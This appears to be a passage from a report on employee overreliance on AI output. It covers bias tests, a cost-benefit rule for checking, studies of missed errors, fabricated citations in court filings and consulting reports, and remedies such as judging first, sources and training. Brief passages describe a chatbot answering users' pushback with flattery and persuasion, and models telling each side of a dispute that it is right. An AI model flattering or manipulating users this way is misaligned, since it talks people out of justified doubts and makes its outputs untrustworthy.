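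Swapping names also takes fewer cases than comparing different people. Suppose an employer runs 400 résumés through a tool twice, changing only the name. The tool shortlists 140 under both names, 60 only under the first and 20 only under the second. The shortlisting rates are the same as before, 50% and 40%, but only the 80 résumés whose result changed count towards the comparison. The gap is (60 − 20) ÷ √80, or about 4.5 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for two separate groups of 400. Chatbots often vary their answers even when the input is the same, but this random variation should favour each name about equally often.

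An employee can check for bias on a small scale by changing a name and comparing the results. If a chatbot drafts a performance review for Maria, her manager can run the same notes again under the name Mark. One comparison can't show that the tool is biased, but if it describes Mark as "decisive" where it described Maria as "supportive", the manager can correct the review before anyone else reads it.

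The same method can show whether a model tends to agree with whoever is asking. One test that Naveed and Fain used gives a model both sides of a dispute in turn, to see whether it tells each person they were in the right. An employee could ask about a proposal once as a supporter and once as an opponent, or present her own draft as a colleague's. If the verdict changes with the person asking, she should give it little weight.

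A name swap finds only bias that depends on the name. Comparing how different groups fare across a batch of candidates can show other bias. For example, a tool might mark down career breaks or part-time work, which are more common in some groups than others. For this comparison, the employer needs to record who was eligible, whom the tool recommended and whom staff chose. Comparing the last two also shows whether staff reduced the tool's bias or added to it.

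An employee who writes down her own shortlist before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with, though the AI's can still influence her. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed. But a record of first judgements lets the employer see what employees changed after seeing the AI's output. If most of the changes across a department favour one group, the employer has a reason to examine the tool.

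| Check | Employee's part | Employer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Swap names or groups | Rerun an output that affects a particular person | Test hundreds of cases before adopting a tool and after each update |
| Swap the stated opinion | Ask from both sides, or leave one's own view out | Test whether the tool's verdict depends on who is asking |
| Compare batches | Report a suspected pattern | Keep the records, compare equally qualified people and investigate gaps |
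| Judge first | Write down a view before opening the output | Allow time for it and look at which way people change their minds |

Employees can reasonably be responsible for the individual outputs they use, but only the employer has enough cases to detect a ten-point gap between groups. The employer may also be the only one that should hold the race and gender data this requires, since people choosing between candidates are usually better off not seeing it.

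## Deciding which outputs to check and how thoroughly

Every check takes time, whether the aim is to find bias or a wrong figure, and some checks cost more than the errors they would prevent. As a rule, a check is worth making when:

chance of error × chance the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of checking

The left side is the harm the check would prevent on average. It weights each error by the harm it would do, whereas the earlier formula for errors that slip through counts a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose equally.

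Suppose a check takes 20 minutes of an employee's time at $75 an hour, so it costs $25, and finds 80% of errors.

| Chance of error | Loss if the error gets through | Average saving from the check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5,000 | 2% × 80% × $5,000 = $80 | Check |
| 2% | $200 | 2% × 80% × $200 = $3.20 | Skip |
| 0.2% | $5,000 | 0.2% × 80% × $5,000 = $8 | Skip |
| 0.2% | $50,000 | 0.2% × 80% × $50,000 = $80 | Check |

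Skipping a check is therefore not always overreliance. For 1,000 outputs like the one in the third row, checking would cost $25,000 and prevent only $8,000 in losses. An employee who skipped all those checks would have decided sensibly each time, yet she would count as over-reliant under the process definition, and under the outcome definition whenever an error got through.

The last row shows why some outputs still need checking as models improve. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the loss an error must cause for this check to pay for itself rises from about $1,560 to about $15,600. An error in most routine emails would cost less than the lower amount, but an error in the price in a large tender would probably cost more than the higher one.

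A quick check can be worth making even when a thorough one isn't. Suppose spending two minutes with the source costs $2.50 and finds 40% of errors. In the third row, this saves $4 on average, so the employee should make the quick check and skip the thorough one. In the second row, it saves only $1.60, so she should skip both checks.

The loss also depends on how many people will use the output. A $10 mistake in one customer's letter doesn't justify 20 minutes of checking. If the letter is a template for 1,000 customers, the possible loss is $10,000, and at a 2% error rate the same check saves $160 on average.

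### When nobody knows the error rate

An employee rarely knows how often a tool makes mistakes on her particular task, and published error rates are a poor substitute. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer, but companies have since updated their tools. The best models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed 2% to 4% of easy questions, but those figures aren't error rates for any particular job either.

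She can instead work out how low the error rate must be for skipping the check to make sense. For a $5,000 loss and the same $25 check, it must be below 25 ÷ (80% × 5,000), or 0.625%, which is one output in 160. She then needs to know only whether the true rate is below that. To be 95% confident of this from experience alone, her team would need to have checked about 480 similar outputs in a row without finding an error, using checks good enough to find them. Few teams have such a record, so checking is the safer default for losses of this size.

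In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, Gogovi (2026) recommends matching the amount of checking to the tool. Students on this course at Lehigh University learn to check every reference that a general-purpose chatbot produces from memory, and a 25% sample of the output from tools that extract information directly from papers. The principle is sound, but Gogovi's 30% to 50% error rate for chatbot references comes from older work and may be well out of date.

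Sampling is better for judging the overall quality of a batch than for finding every error in it. Suppose an employee opens five references at random from a list of 20. If four of the 20 are false, she has a 72% chance of opening at least one of them, and can then check the rest. If only one is false, she has a 75% chance of missing it. A sample is therefore enough where an occasional error does little harm, but not where a single false reference could discredit the document.

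### Why people miss rare errors

People get worse at finding things that seldom appear, but the rule treats the chance of finding an error as fixed. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten had a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people mostly become more willing to answer "nothing there", rather than less able to see the object.

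Trained professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists there missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the six also knew the session was a study and no patient depended on them.

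If the same happens with AI output, a more accurate tool makes a check less valuable both because there are fewer errors to find and because people find a smaller share of them. In the last row of the table, the check saves $80 on average if the employee finds 80% of errors, but only $50 if she finds 50%. The check is still worth making, but she may not feel that it is. If she checks 1,000 outputs, two of them wrong, and wrongly doubts 1% of the correct ones, she would raise about ten false alarms and catch only one or two real errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises the possibility that people will stop fact-checking altogether once AI is right often enough.

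These miss rates come from searching pictures and may not carry over to reading a memo. The effect is likely to be strongest when someone checks a text by scanning it for anything that looks wrong. Someone who looks up every citation in a database depends less on staying alert, because a search for a case that isn't in the database returns no results, whether or not she expected that.

### What each kind of check can find

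The table lists common checks, roughly from the cheapest and weakest to the most expensive and strongest.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the output | Contradictions, figures that clash with one another | False statements that sound plausible; omissions |
| Ask the same chatbot | Slips that it corrects on a second attempt | Errors that it repeats or defends |
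| Ask another model | Errors that only the first model makes | Errors that both models make |
| Open the source | Invented sources, misquotations, claims the source doesn't support | Errors in the source itself; better sources that nobody cited |
| Recalculate or run tests | Wrong arithmetic, code that fails | Wrong inputs or assumptions; situations the tests don't cover |
| Ask an expert | Weak arguments, outdated rules, missing points | Details the expert doesn't know or has no time to look up |

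The order is only a rough guide, because the right check depends on which error would do the most harm. An expert who skims a legal brief for the quality of its argument may overlook an invented case that a free search would expose in a minute.

Asking the same chatbot to check its output takes almost no effort, but it can make matters worse. Axios describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to expose mistakes in an AI's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery. A user with a justified doubt could therefore be talked out of it.

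A second model helps check the first only if the two make different errors. If each model is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one question in 2,500. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, tested more than 350 models and found that their errors were far from independent. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models, even those from different companies, made especially similar errors. Disagreement between two models is still a good reason to look further, but their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears.

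Checking a source means confirming that it exists and that it supports the claim, and people often stop after the first step. In legal work, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a free search tool from the Free Law Project, the non-profit that published the article, can show whether a cited case exists, but only a careful read can show whether it supports the point. Finding out whether a later court has overturned the case takes a citator, a tool that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. None of these checks would reveal that a brief concedes a point the client could have won. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes did this in tests of AI-written briefs, and that spotting it takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

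Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a post on a blog about chatbot failures, describes a lawyer whose filing cited real cases but included quotations that did not exist. When he learned this, he only removed the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so he presumably knew that chatbots make things up. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

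### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings provide the best-documented examples of skipped checks. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions about invented citations and other false AI-generated material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

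Looking up whether a case exists might take a minute, which costs $1.25 at $75 an hour. If the search finds every invented case and missing one could cost $5,000, the search is worth doing unless fewer than one citation in 4,000 is invented. There is probably no legal task on which anyone could be that confident in citations a chatbot gives from memory.

Some fabricated details take longer to find. In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt over his brief in a murder appeal. *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, presuming that it would produce "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist.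 The passages the court questioned included statements that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt.

The lawyer told Reuters he had made an honest mistake and had not understood how far AI can invent facts. The justices found it hard to believe that he was unaware of the problem and said they would refer him to a disciplinary board.

ChatGPT had material from the trial and still produced false testimony. A tool that works from documents may make fewer errors than one that doesn't, but with a client facing life in prison, checking a 25% sample would have been far too little. Somebody needed to check every quoted statement against the transcript. Because the transcript was computer-generated, the most important passages probably needed checking against the official record as well.

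The opposing party can also miss errors. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a dog custody dispute in which a court order cited two cases that did not exist. One party's lawyer cited them again on appeal, and the opposing lawyer pointed out only then that they were invented. Both lawyers and the judge could have looked up the cases, but each may have assumed that someone else had.

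### Deloitte's refund and EY's withdrawn report

Consulting firms have made similar mistakes in paid work. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a 237-page report to the government on the computer system that automates welfare penalties. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problem when he read that the report credited a law professor there with a book outside her field that he had never heard of (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

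Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI tool. The firm also refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. It maintains that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but readers could not use references to nonexistent papers to judge whether the findings were sound.

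Suppose Deloitte had paid someone A$150 an hour to spend 20 hours looking up the references, with an 80% chance of finding the problem. Under the rule, the refund alone would have justified that A$3,000 if Deloitte had seen more than about a 4% chance of such errors. Including the damage to its reputation would lower that threshold.

In May 2026, EY Canada withdrew a report on fraud in loyalty schemes. GPTZero, which sells software that detects AI-written text, had found that 16 of the report's 27 references were hallucinated, or made up by AI (Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026)). EY said it was "reviewing the circumstances" behind the publication, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*. GPTZero benefits commercially from such findings, but anyone can check whether a reference exists. GPTZero's estimate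 that AI wrote 72% of the text is much harder to confirm.

Different checks would have caught different errors in EY's report. International Accounting Bulletin noted that the report gave $200 billion as both the size of the whole loyalty market and the value of unredeemed points. A careful reader could spot that without opening any sources. But the report also cited a McKinsey report that does not exist, and because the reference looks normal, a reader would have to look it up to find the error. Looking up all 27 references at two minutes each would have taken less than an hour.

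In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, said that its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). KPMG might have caught the problem by emailing each organisation before publication.

### Why these cases give no error rate

These cases show what can happen when someone skips a check, but not how often people skip checks or how often an error results. Calculating either rate would require knowing how many filings or reports people prepared with AI, including those without errors. Charlotin explains that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers court decisions, not all fake citations. It therefore omits invented cases that lawyers find before filing and errors that everyone overlooks.

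Even the trend is hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". More careful checking could also have contributed, or judges may mention the problem less often. The most recent figure may also rise as he finds more decisions.

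*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's collection of British cases, puts 64% of its 100 entries in a category for people without a lawyer and 18% in one for lawyers and law firms. Lee warns that these shares do not establish comparative rates of error, because they describe only the collection. Readers therefore can't use them to tell which group is more careful. In some entries, the use of AI is also only suspected or is disputed.

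An audit gives a better estimate of how often errors occur than a list of scandals does, because it draws on all the documents. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist, and found that journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of such errors. An employer could run a small version of this audit by picking 200 finished documents at random and looking up every reference.

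### When someone else pays for the error

The rule is based on the whole loss, but an employee may consider only her own share. If skipping the check in the first row of the table could cost a client $4,500 and her $500, the check is worth $80 to the two of them together but only $8 to her. She would skip it, which would be rational from her own point of view.

The New Mexico appeal is an extreme case. Suppose that comparing the brief with the transcript would have taken ten hours at $300 an hour and found 80% of errors. If the $5,000 fine were all that was at stake, this $3,000 check would be worthwhile only when the chance of an error was above 75%. But the client had far more at stake than his lawyer. A public defender has had to take over his appeal, which is still pending.

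A New York judge warned in January 2026 that errors in AI-assisted briefs waste the time and money of opponents and courts, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A March 2026 paper on service workers, mentioned by Axios, found that they neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

Inside a company, the work of fixing poor AI output often falls on whoever receives it. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article by Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, defines workslop as AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The sender saves time, but the recipient has to work out what is wrong or missing and then redo the work or send it back.

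The article draws on a survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers by BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab. Forty percent said they had received workslop in the past month, and each instance took them nearly two hours on average to deal with, which would cost about $150 at $75 an hour. If a $25 check by the sender prevented 80% of these problems, checking every document would save the company money when more than about one in five would otherwise cause a problem.

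The survey can't show how common such documents are. Recipients decided what counted as workslop, and they could not always know whether a colleague had used AI or just written a poor memo. They also estimated the lost time from memory, and BetterUp sells services to companies that want to fix such problems. The figures are better evidence that many workers feel they are cleaning up after colleagues than of how much time they lose doing it.

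A company may sensibly leave checking to someone who does it better, so passing on unchecked work isn't always careless. A junior analyst could send a lawyer a draft marked "figures checked against the accounts, legal points not checked", so that the lawyer knows where to look. Workslop arises when the sender doesn't say what was checked and the recipient assumes that the polished document has already been reviewed.

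### Using AI only where one can check the result

If an employee knows too little to recognise an error, she has almost no chance of finding one, so by the rule it is not worth checking the output herself. Instead of accepting it unchecked, she can ask someone who can judge it, or do the task without AI.

Many junior software developers seem to reason this way. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports on interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil about when they use AI. Their main criterion was whether they could check the result, rather than the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One explained, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do".

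They tended to use AI for page layouts, simple database operations, automated tests and syntax they had forgotten. These tasks usually have a known right answer or follow a standard pattern. They avoided it for overall system design, infrastructure settings and business rules, such as how a bank calculates a fee. Code for a business rule can run without errors and still apply the wrong rule, and only someone who knows the business will notice. They also did some tasks by hand because it was quicker. This fits the part of the rule about the effort of checking, since an output that takes longer to check than to produce by hand saves no time.

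Two of the developers described exceptions. One used AI to connect an application to Google Maps without understanding how the connection worked. He had a colleague review it but still felt uneasy. The other let AI write a business rule for a financial project although he had not mastered the rule. The client found an error, and the team had to roll back operations.

Bastos and Ribeiro argue that these cases show what happens when people ignore the criterion. The cases also show that people who endorse it sometimes break it. The developer with the faulty business rule was one of three who worked under pressure to be productive with AI, at companies whose deadlines already assumed its use. Employers who set such deadlines may be pushing junior staff towards tasks they would otherwise avoid.

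There is reason to be cautious about what the developers said about themselves in the interviews. Nearly all of them said AI makes people dependent, but nearly all denied that it had happened to them. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and LinkedIn, and only one person coded the transcripts. The study therefore can't show how many junior developers work this way, or whether those who do let fewer errors through.

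The criterion also has a drawback for people who are still learning. If they used AI only for what they had already mastered, they would get no help with unfamiliar work, where it could save the most time, but using it more widely might keep them from ever learning enough to check it. Several of the developers worried that they were learning less deeply than programmers who had trained without AI. A partial solution is to use AI first to learn and then to do the work. A junior developer can ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar business rule, confirm the explanation with a senior colleague, and write down the correct results for a few real cases before the AI writes any code. She can then test the code against those results.

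## What reduces overreliance

One of the better-tested remedies for overreliance is having people record their own answer before they see the AI's. For example, a junior developer can write down the correct results before the AI writes any code, then compare the code's output with them. Other remedies include warnings, links to sources, training and changes to how a team works. Anything that makes people more suspicious of AI will reduce overreliance, so a fair test of a remedy also counts how often people reject correct output.

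### Judging first

In *To Trust or to Think*, published before chatbots were common, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. In a task about nutrition, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the AI's advice and an explanation. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

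*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) is a more recent test with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

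A random third of the trainees answered before they saw the AI's recommendation, a third saw it from the start, and a third had no AI. The recommendations were right in half the scenarios. An answer counted as right only if both the plan and the reason matched an answer key that seven experts had reviewed.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI's recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
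| Wrong recommendations copied in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI was wrong, trainees who judged first did about as well as those who had no AI. The last row does not clearly show that judging first made them ignore good advice, but the estimate is imprecise. By my calculation from Yan's figures, it is consistent with anything from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about three.

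Even a one-point loss could matter with an accurate tool. If the table's figures held elsewhere, judging first would add 16 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong and subtract one point when it was right, so it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 6% of the time. With a tool that is wrong 3% of the time, accuracy would fall by about half a point, and people would also spend longer on each answer. Judging first therefore makes most sense when following a wrong answer does far more harm than missing a right one.

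Yan's experiment used fixed recommendations and multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't show how the method works in a live conversation. The two groups also followed slightly different procedures after their first answer. Two weeks later, when nobody had AI, the groups' scores did not differ clearly. Judging first may help people with the decision at hand without improving their judgment in general.

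### Warnings and marked uncertainty

A notice that AI can make mistakes takes almost no effort to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In one experiment, such a notice did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a reminder with two more elaborate designs. The researchers gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for the advice to be wrong about half the time. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

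| How the advice appeared | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. The other two designs reduced overreliance more, but people who saw them also seemed to follow less of the right advice. Those drops could be due to chance.

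Suppose people disagree with the AI 100 times and the AI is right in 80 of those cases. At the rates in the table, highlighting would stop people from following about four wrong answers, but it would also lead them to reject about 11 more right ones. An employer who measured only overreliance would see an improvement because that measure leaves out the right answers people reject.

The reminder did not work as well on a second task, in which people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may stop noticing a reminder that never changes. Their participants saw it only a few times, whereas an employee might see it thousands of times a year.

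In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more when it highlighted uncertainty word by word. A more structured display of uncertainty led them to click fewer links and search the web less. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

In *Safety Nudges* (September 2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues tested warnings attached to particular chatbot answers. They built a browser extension that sends each answer to another company's model, which flags problems such as overconfidence or possibly made-up information. The extension recorded its flags for a week without showing them to the 45 participants, then showed them for a week.

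All but one participant said the tool made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed little. They asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of the hidden flags and 10.8% of the visible ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no control group, and its log would not show checks made outside the chat. The researchers also did not establish which answers were wrong, so the results can't show whether the flags helped participants detect errors.

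The flags may also have given false reassurance. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and participants reported looking for other viewpoints less often in the second week. When the researchers tested the flagging model on 100 conversations, it matched their own labels on whether there was a problem in only 75. An employer who installs such a tool should tell staff that answers without a flag still need checking.

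More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments on three kinds of task in which people caught more errors after reading where the AI tended to fail. An employee who reads "This tool often misses exclusions in insurance policies" knows to check the exclusions, unlike one who reads only "AI can make mistakes."

### Explanations and sources

An explanation helps mainly when it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using mazes and a simulated AI that suggested the exit. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and solving it took much more effort than following the AI's route. People had less reason to use an explanation when it was hard to follow or the maze was easy.

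A chatbot's written reasons often don't reduce the work of checking its answer, because the reader has to check the reasons too. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of verifying AI answers about documents: with the whole document, with passages that a search program had picked from it, and with an explanation that a language model had written. The passages and the explanations both made people faster, but people who read the explanations relied more on the AI's answers and became worse at spotting wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple checks, although the whole document may be more accurate for complex ones.

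Sources can also help people notice when an answer lacks support. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. The physicians also judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer. Both the model and the physicians were right more often when at least one source supported the answer.

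This is a correlation, and questions with good sources may be easier. Still, it gives employees a practical rule, which is to treat an answer as unverified if none of the cited sources supports it, however well it reads. Employers can make this easier by choosing tools that show the relevant passage beside each claim, so nobody has to search a 60-page file. Staff would still need to look elsewhere for anything the answer left out.

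### Training

Training can make people feel better informed without making them better at deciding which answers to accept. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to read either a roughly four-minute text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, or a brief introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

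| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 37% | 19% |

The drop in overreliance could easily be due to chance, but the rise in underreliance was statistically significant. Students who read the full text made the wrong choice on an average of 3.4 of the eight recommendations, compared with 3.0 for the others, yet they felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

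The trial is too small to show that short lessons generally backfire, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced overreliance. But the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* were misled by planted errors even after 20 hours of training, and the consultants who received an overview of prompting did worse than those who had GPT-4 alone.

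Practice may work better than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed common faults in AI answers, then predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it and revised it. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

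Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in a control group. They accepted good prompts almost as often as the control group (74.4% against 79.2%), so they had not simply become suspicious of all prompts. After accepting an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

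These results are encouraging, but the school assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random. The analysis covered 116 pupils and left out 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted or whether pupils checked facts against outside sources.

Teaching people to write better prompts has limits too. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that a lesson on AI and prompting improved a chatbot's advice, partly because the chatbot copied users' wrong rankings less directly. But users' errors still carried over into the chatbot's answers and made the users' final work worse. An employee who forms her own answer before asking a chatbot should therefore write it down but leave it out of the prompt.

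Knowledge of AI is also a weak indicator of skill at catching errors. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people with more AI literacy checked more, but literacy had no clear link to harmful overreliance once the researchers accounted for measures such as vigilance. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate users overestimated their performance more than novices did. Evaluating a course by asking participants how confident they are in using AI could therefore count overconfidence as success.

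Researchers have also tried to teach people which kinds of question a model gets wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues examined why this had not fully worked in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025). They found that models do fail in patterns, but that automatic methods need to get better at finding them. They also proposed testing whether people can use the patterns to predict when a model will go wrong.

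An employer can collect errors its own AI tool has made on its own work. In a training session, staff could review ten of these mixed with ten correct outputs, accept or correct each one, and see the answers straight away. This might help, because Shaw and Nave found that feedback and rewards together made people more discerning.

### Time, responsibility and targets

Even well-trained staff may skip checks if they aren't given time or think checking is someone else's job. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management about responsible use of generative AI. In the survey, 77% named unclear expectations about what responsibility means as a challenge, and 37% named a lack of incentives. One manager at an organisation with many layers of approval said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have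 already approved this".

People whose leaders were committed to responsible AI were more likely to report each practice in the survey, from protecting data to testing for bias. Clear incentives were associated with more audits, but not reliably with protecting data privacy, which people can often do on their own.

The strongest association was with adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Having a policy on generative AI was associated with 14 times the odds of such testing. This is less than a 14-fold increase in probability. For example, it would raise a 5% chance to about 43%. These results are correlations based on people's own reports, and companies that care about responsible AI may both write policies and run tests. The survey also did not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

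**Named responsibility.** A second reviewer helps only if both people keep checking carefully. If one person catches 60% of errors and a second independently catches 60% of the rest, together they catch 84%. If each relies on the other and catches only 35%, together they catch 58%, slightly less than one careful person working alone. A manager can reduce this risk by having each reviewer sign for a different part, such as the figures or the legal points.

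Extra time is more useful if people spend it checking sources. In Puppart and Aru's trial, students who spent longer on wrong recommendations tended to accept fewer of them, but students who spent longer on correct ones tended to reject more of those. Taking longer may have made students doubt all the recommendations, or doubtful students may have taken longer. A manager who adds ten minutes to a deadline should say what the extra time is for, such as checking each figure against the accounts.

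Employers could base a quality target on the number of errors that random audits find in finished work. This is harder to manipulate than a count of prompts, and it gives staff no reason to use AI where it doesn't help. Counting the errors that staff report would be worse, because they could meet the target by not reporting errors. Bans are not an easy alternative, since the Melbourne and KPMG survey found that uploads of company data to public tools were most common where employers had banned generative AI.

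### What EU law asks of employers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with training and overreliance separately. Article 4, as originally adopted, requires companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff have enough AI literacy. The level required depends on people's knowledge and experience and on how they use the system. The article covers ordinary office chatbots as well as specialised tools, and it does not require a particular course or test.

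Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many tools for screening job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that a human overseer can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, known as automation bias. Under Article 26, employers that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

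In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing companies' duty in Article 4 with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy. It also proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. For hiring tools, the new deadline would be December 2027 at the latest. Employers should therefore check the current consolidated text rather than rely on the 2024 version.

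A certificate of attendance from training is weak evidence that staff can catch errors. A disclaimer does not necessarily protect an organisation either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### A plan for a department of 200

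Suppose 200 employees use a chatbot to summarise insurance claims. Each produces three summaries a day, with about 20 factual statements per summary. Their manager wants to know whether they catch the chatbot's errors and how to help them catch more.

She starts with a short anonymous survey about each person's most recent summary. If most people say they just reread it, because finding the right page in the claim file takes too long, that suggests showing the relevant passage beside each statement. If they say they defer to the chatbot on difficult claims, having them judge the claim themselves first is a better choice. She should make only one change, or she won't know which one worked.

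Everyone then takes a baseline test, in which they receive two summaries with their claim files and return corrected versions. Five of the 40 statements contain planted errors of varying severity, and the other 35 are correct, including a few surprising ones.

*EduPanel* (2026) gives an idea of what to expect. Experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest, so the manager needs the same mix of small and large errors in both tests. The experts often recognised errors but rarely changed their own ratings, so she should score the corrected summaries as well as whether people noticed a problem.

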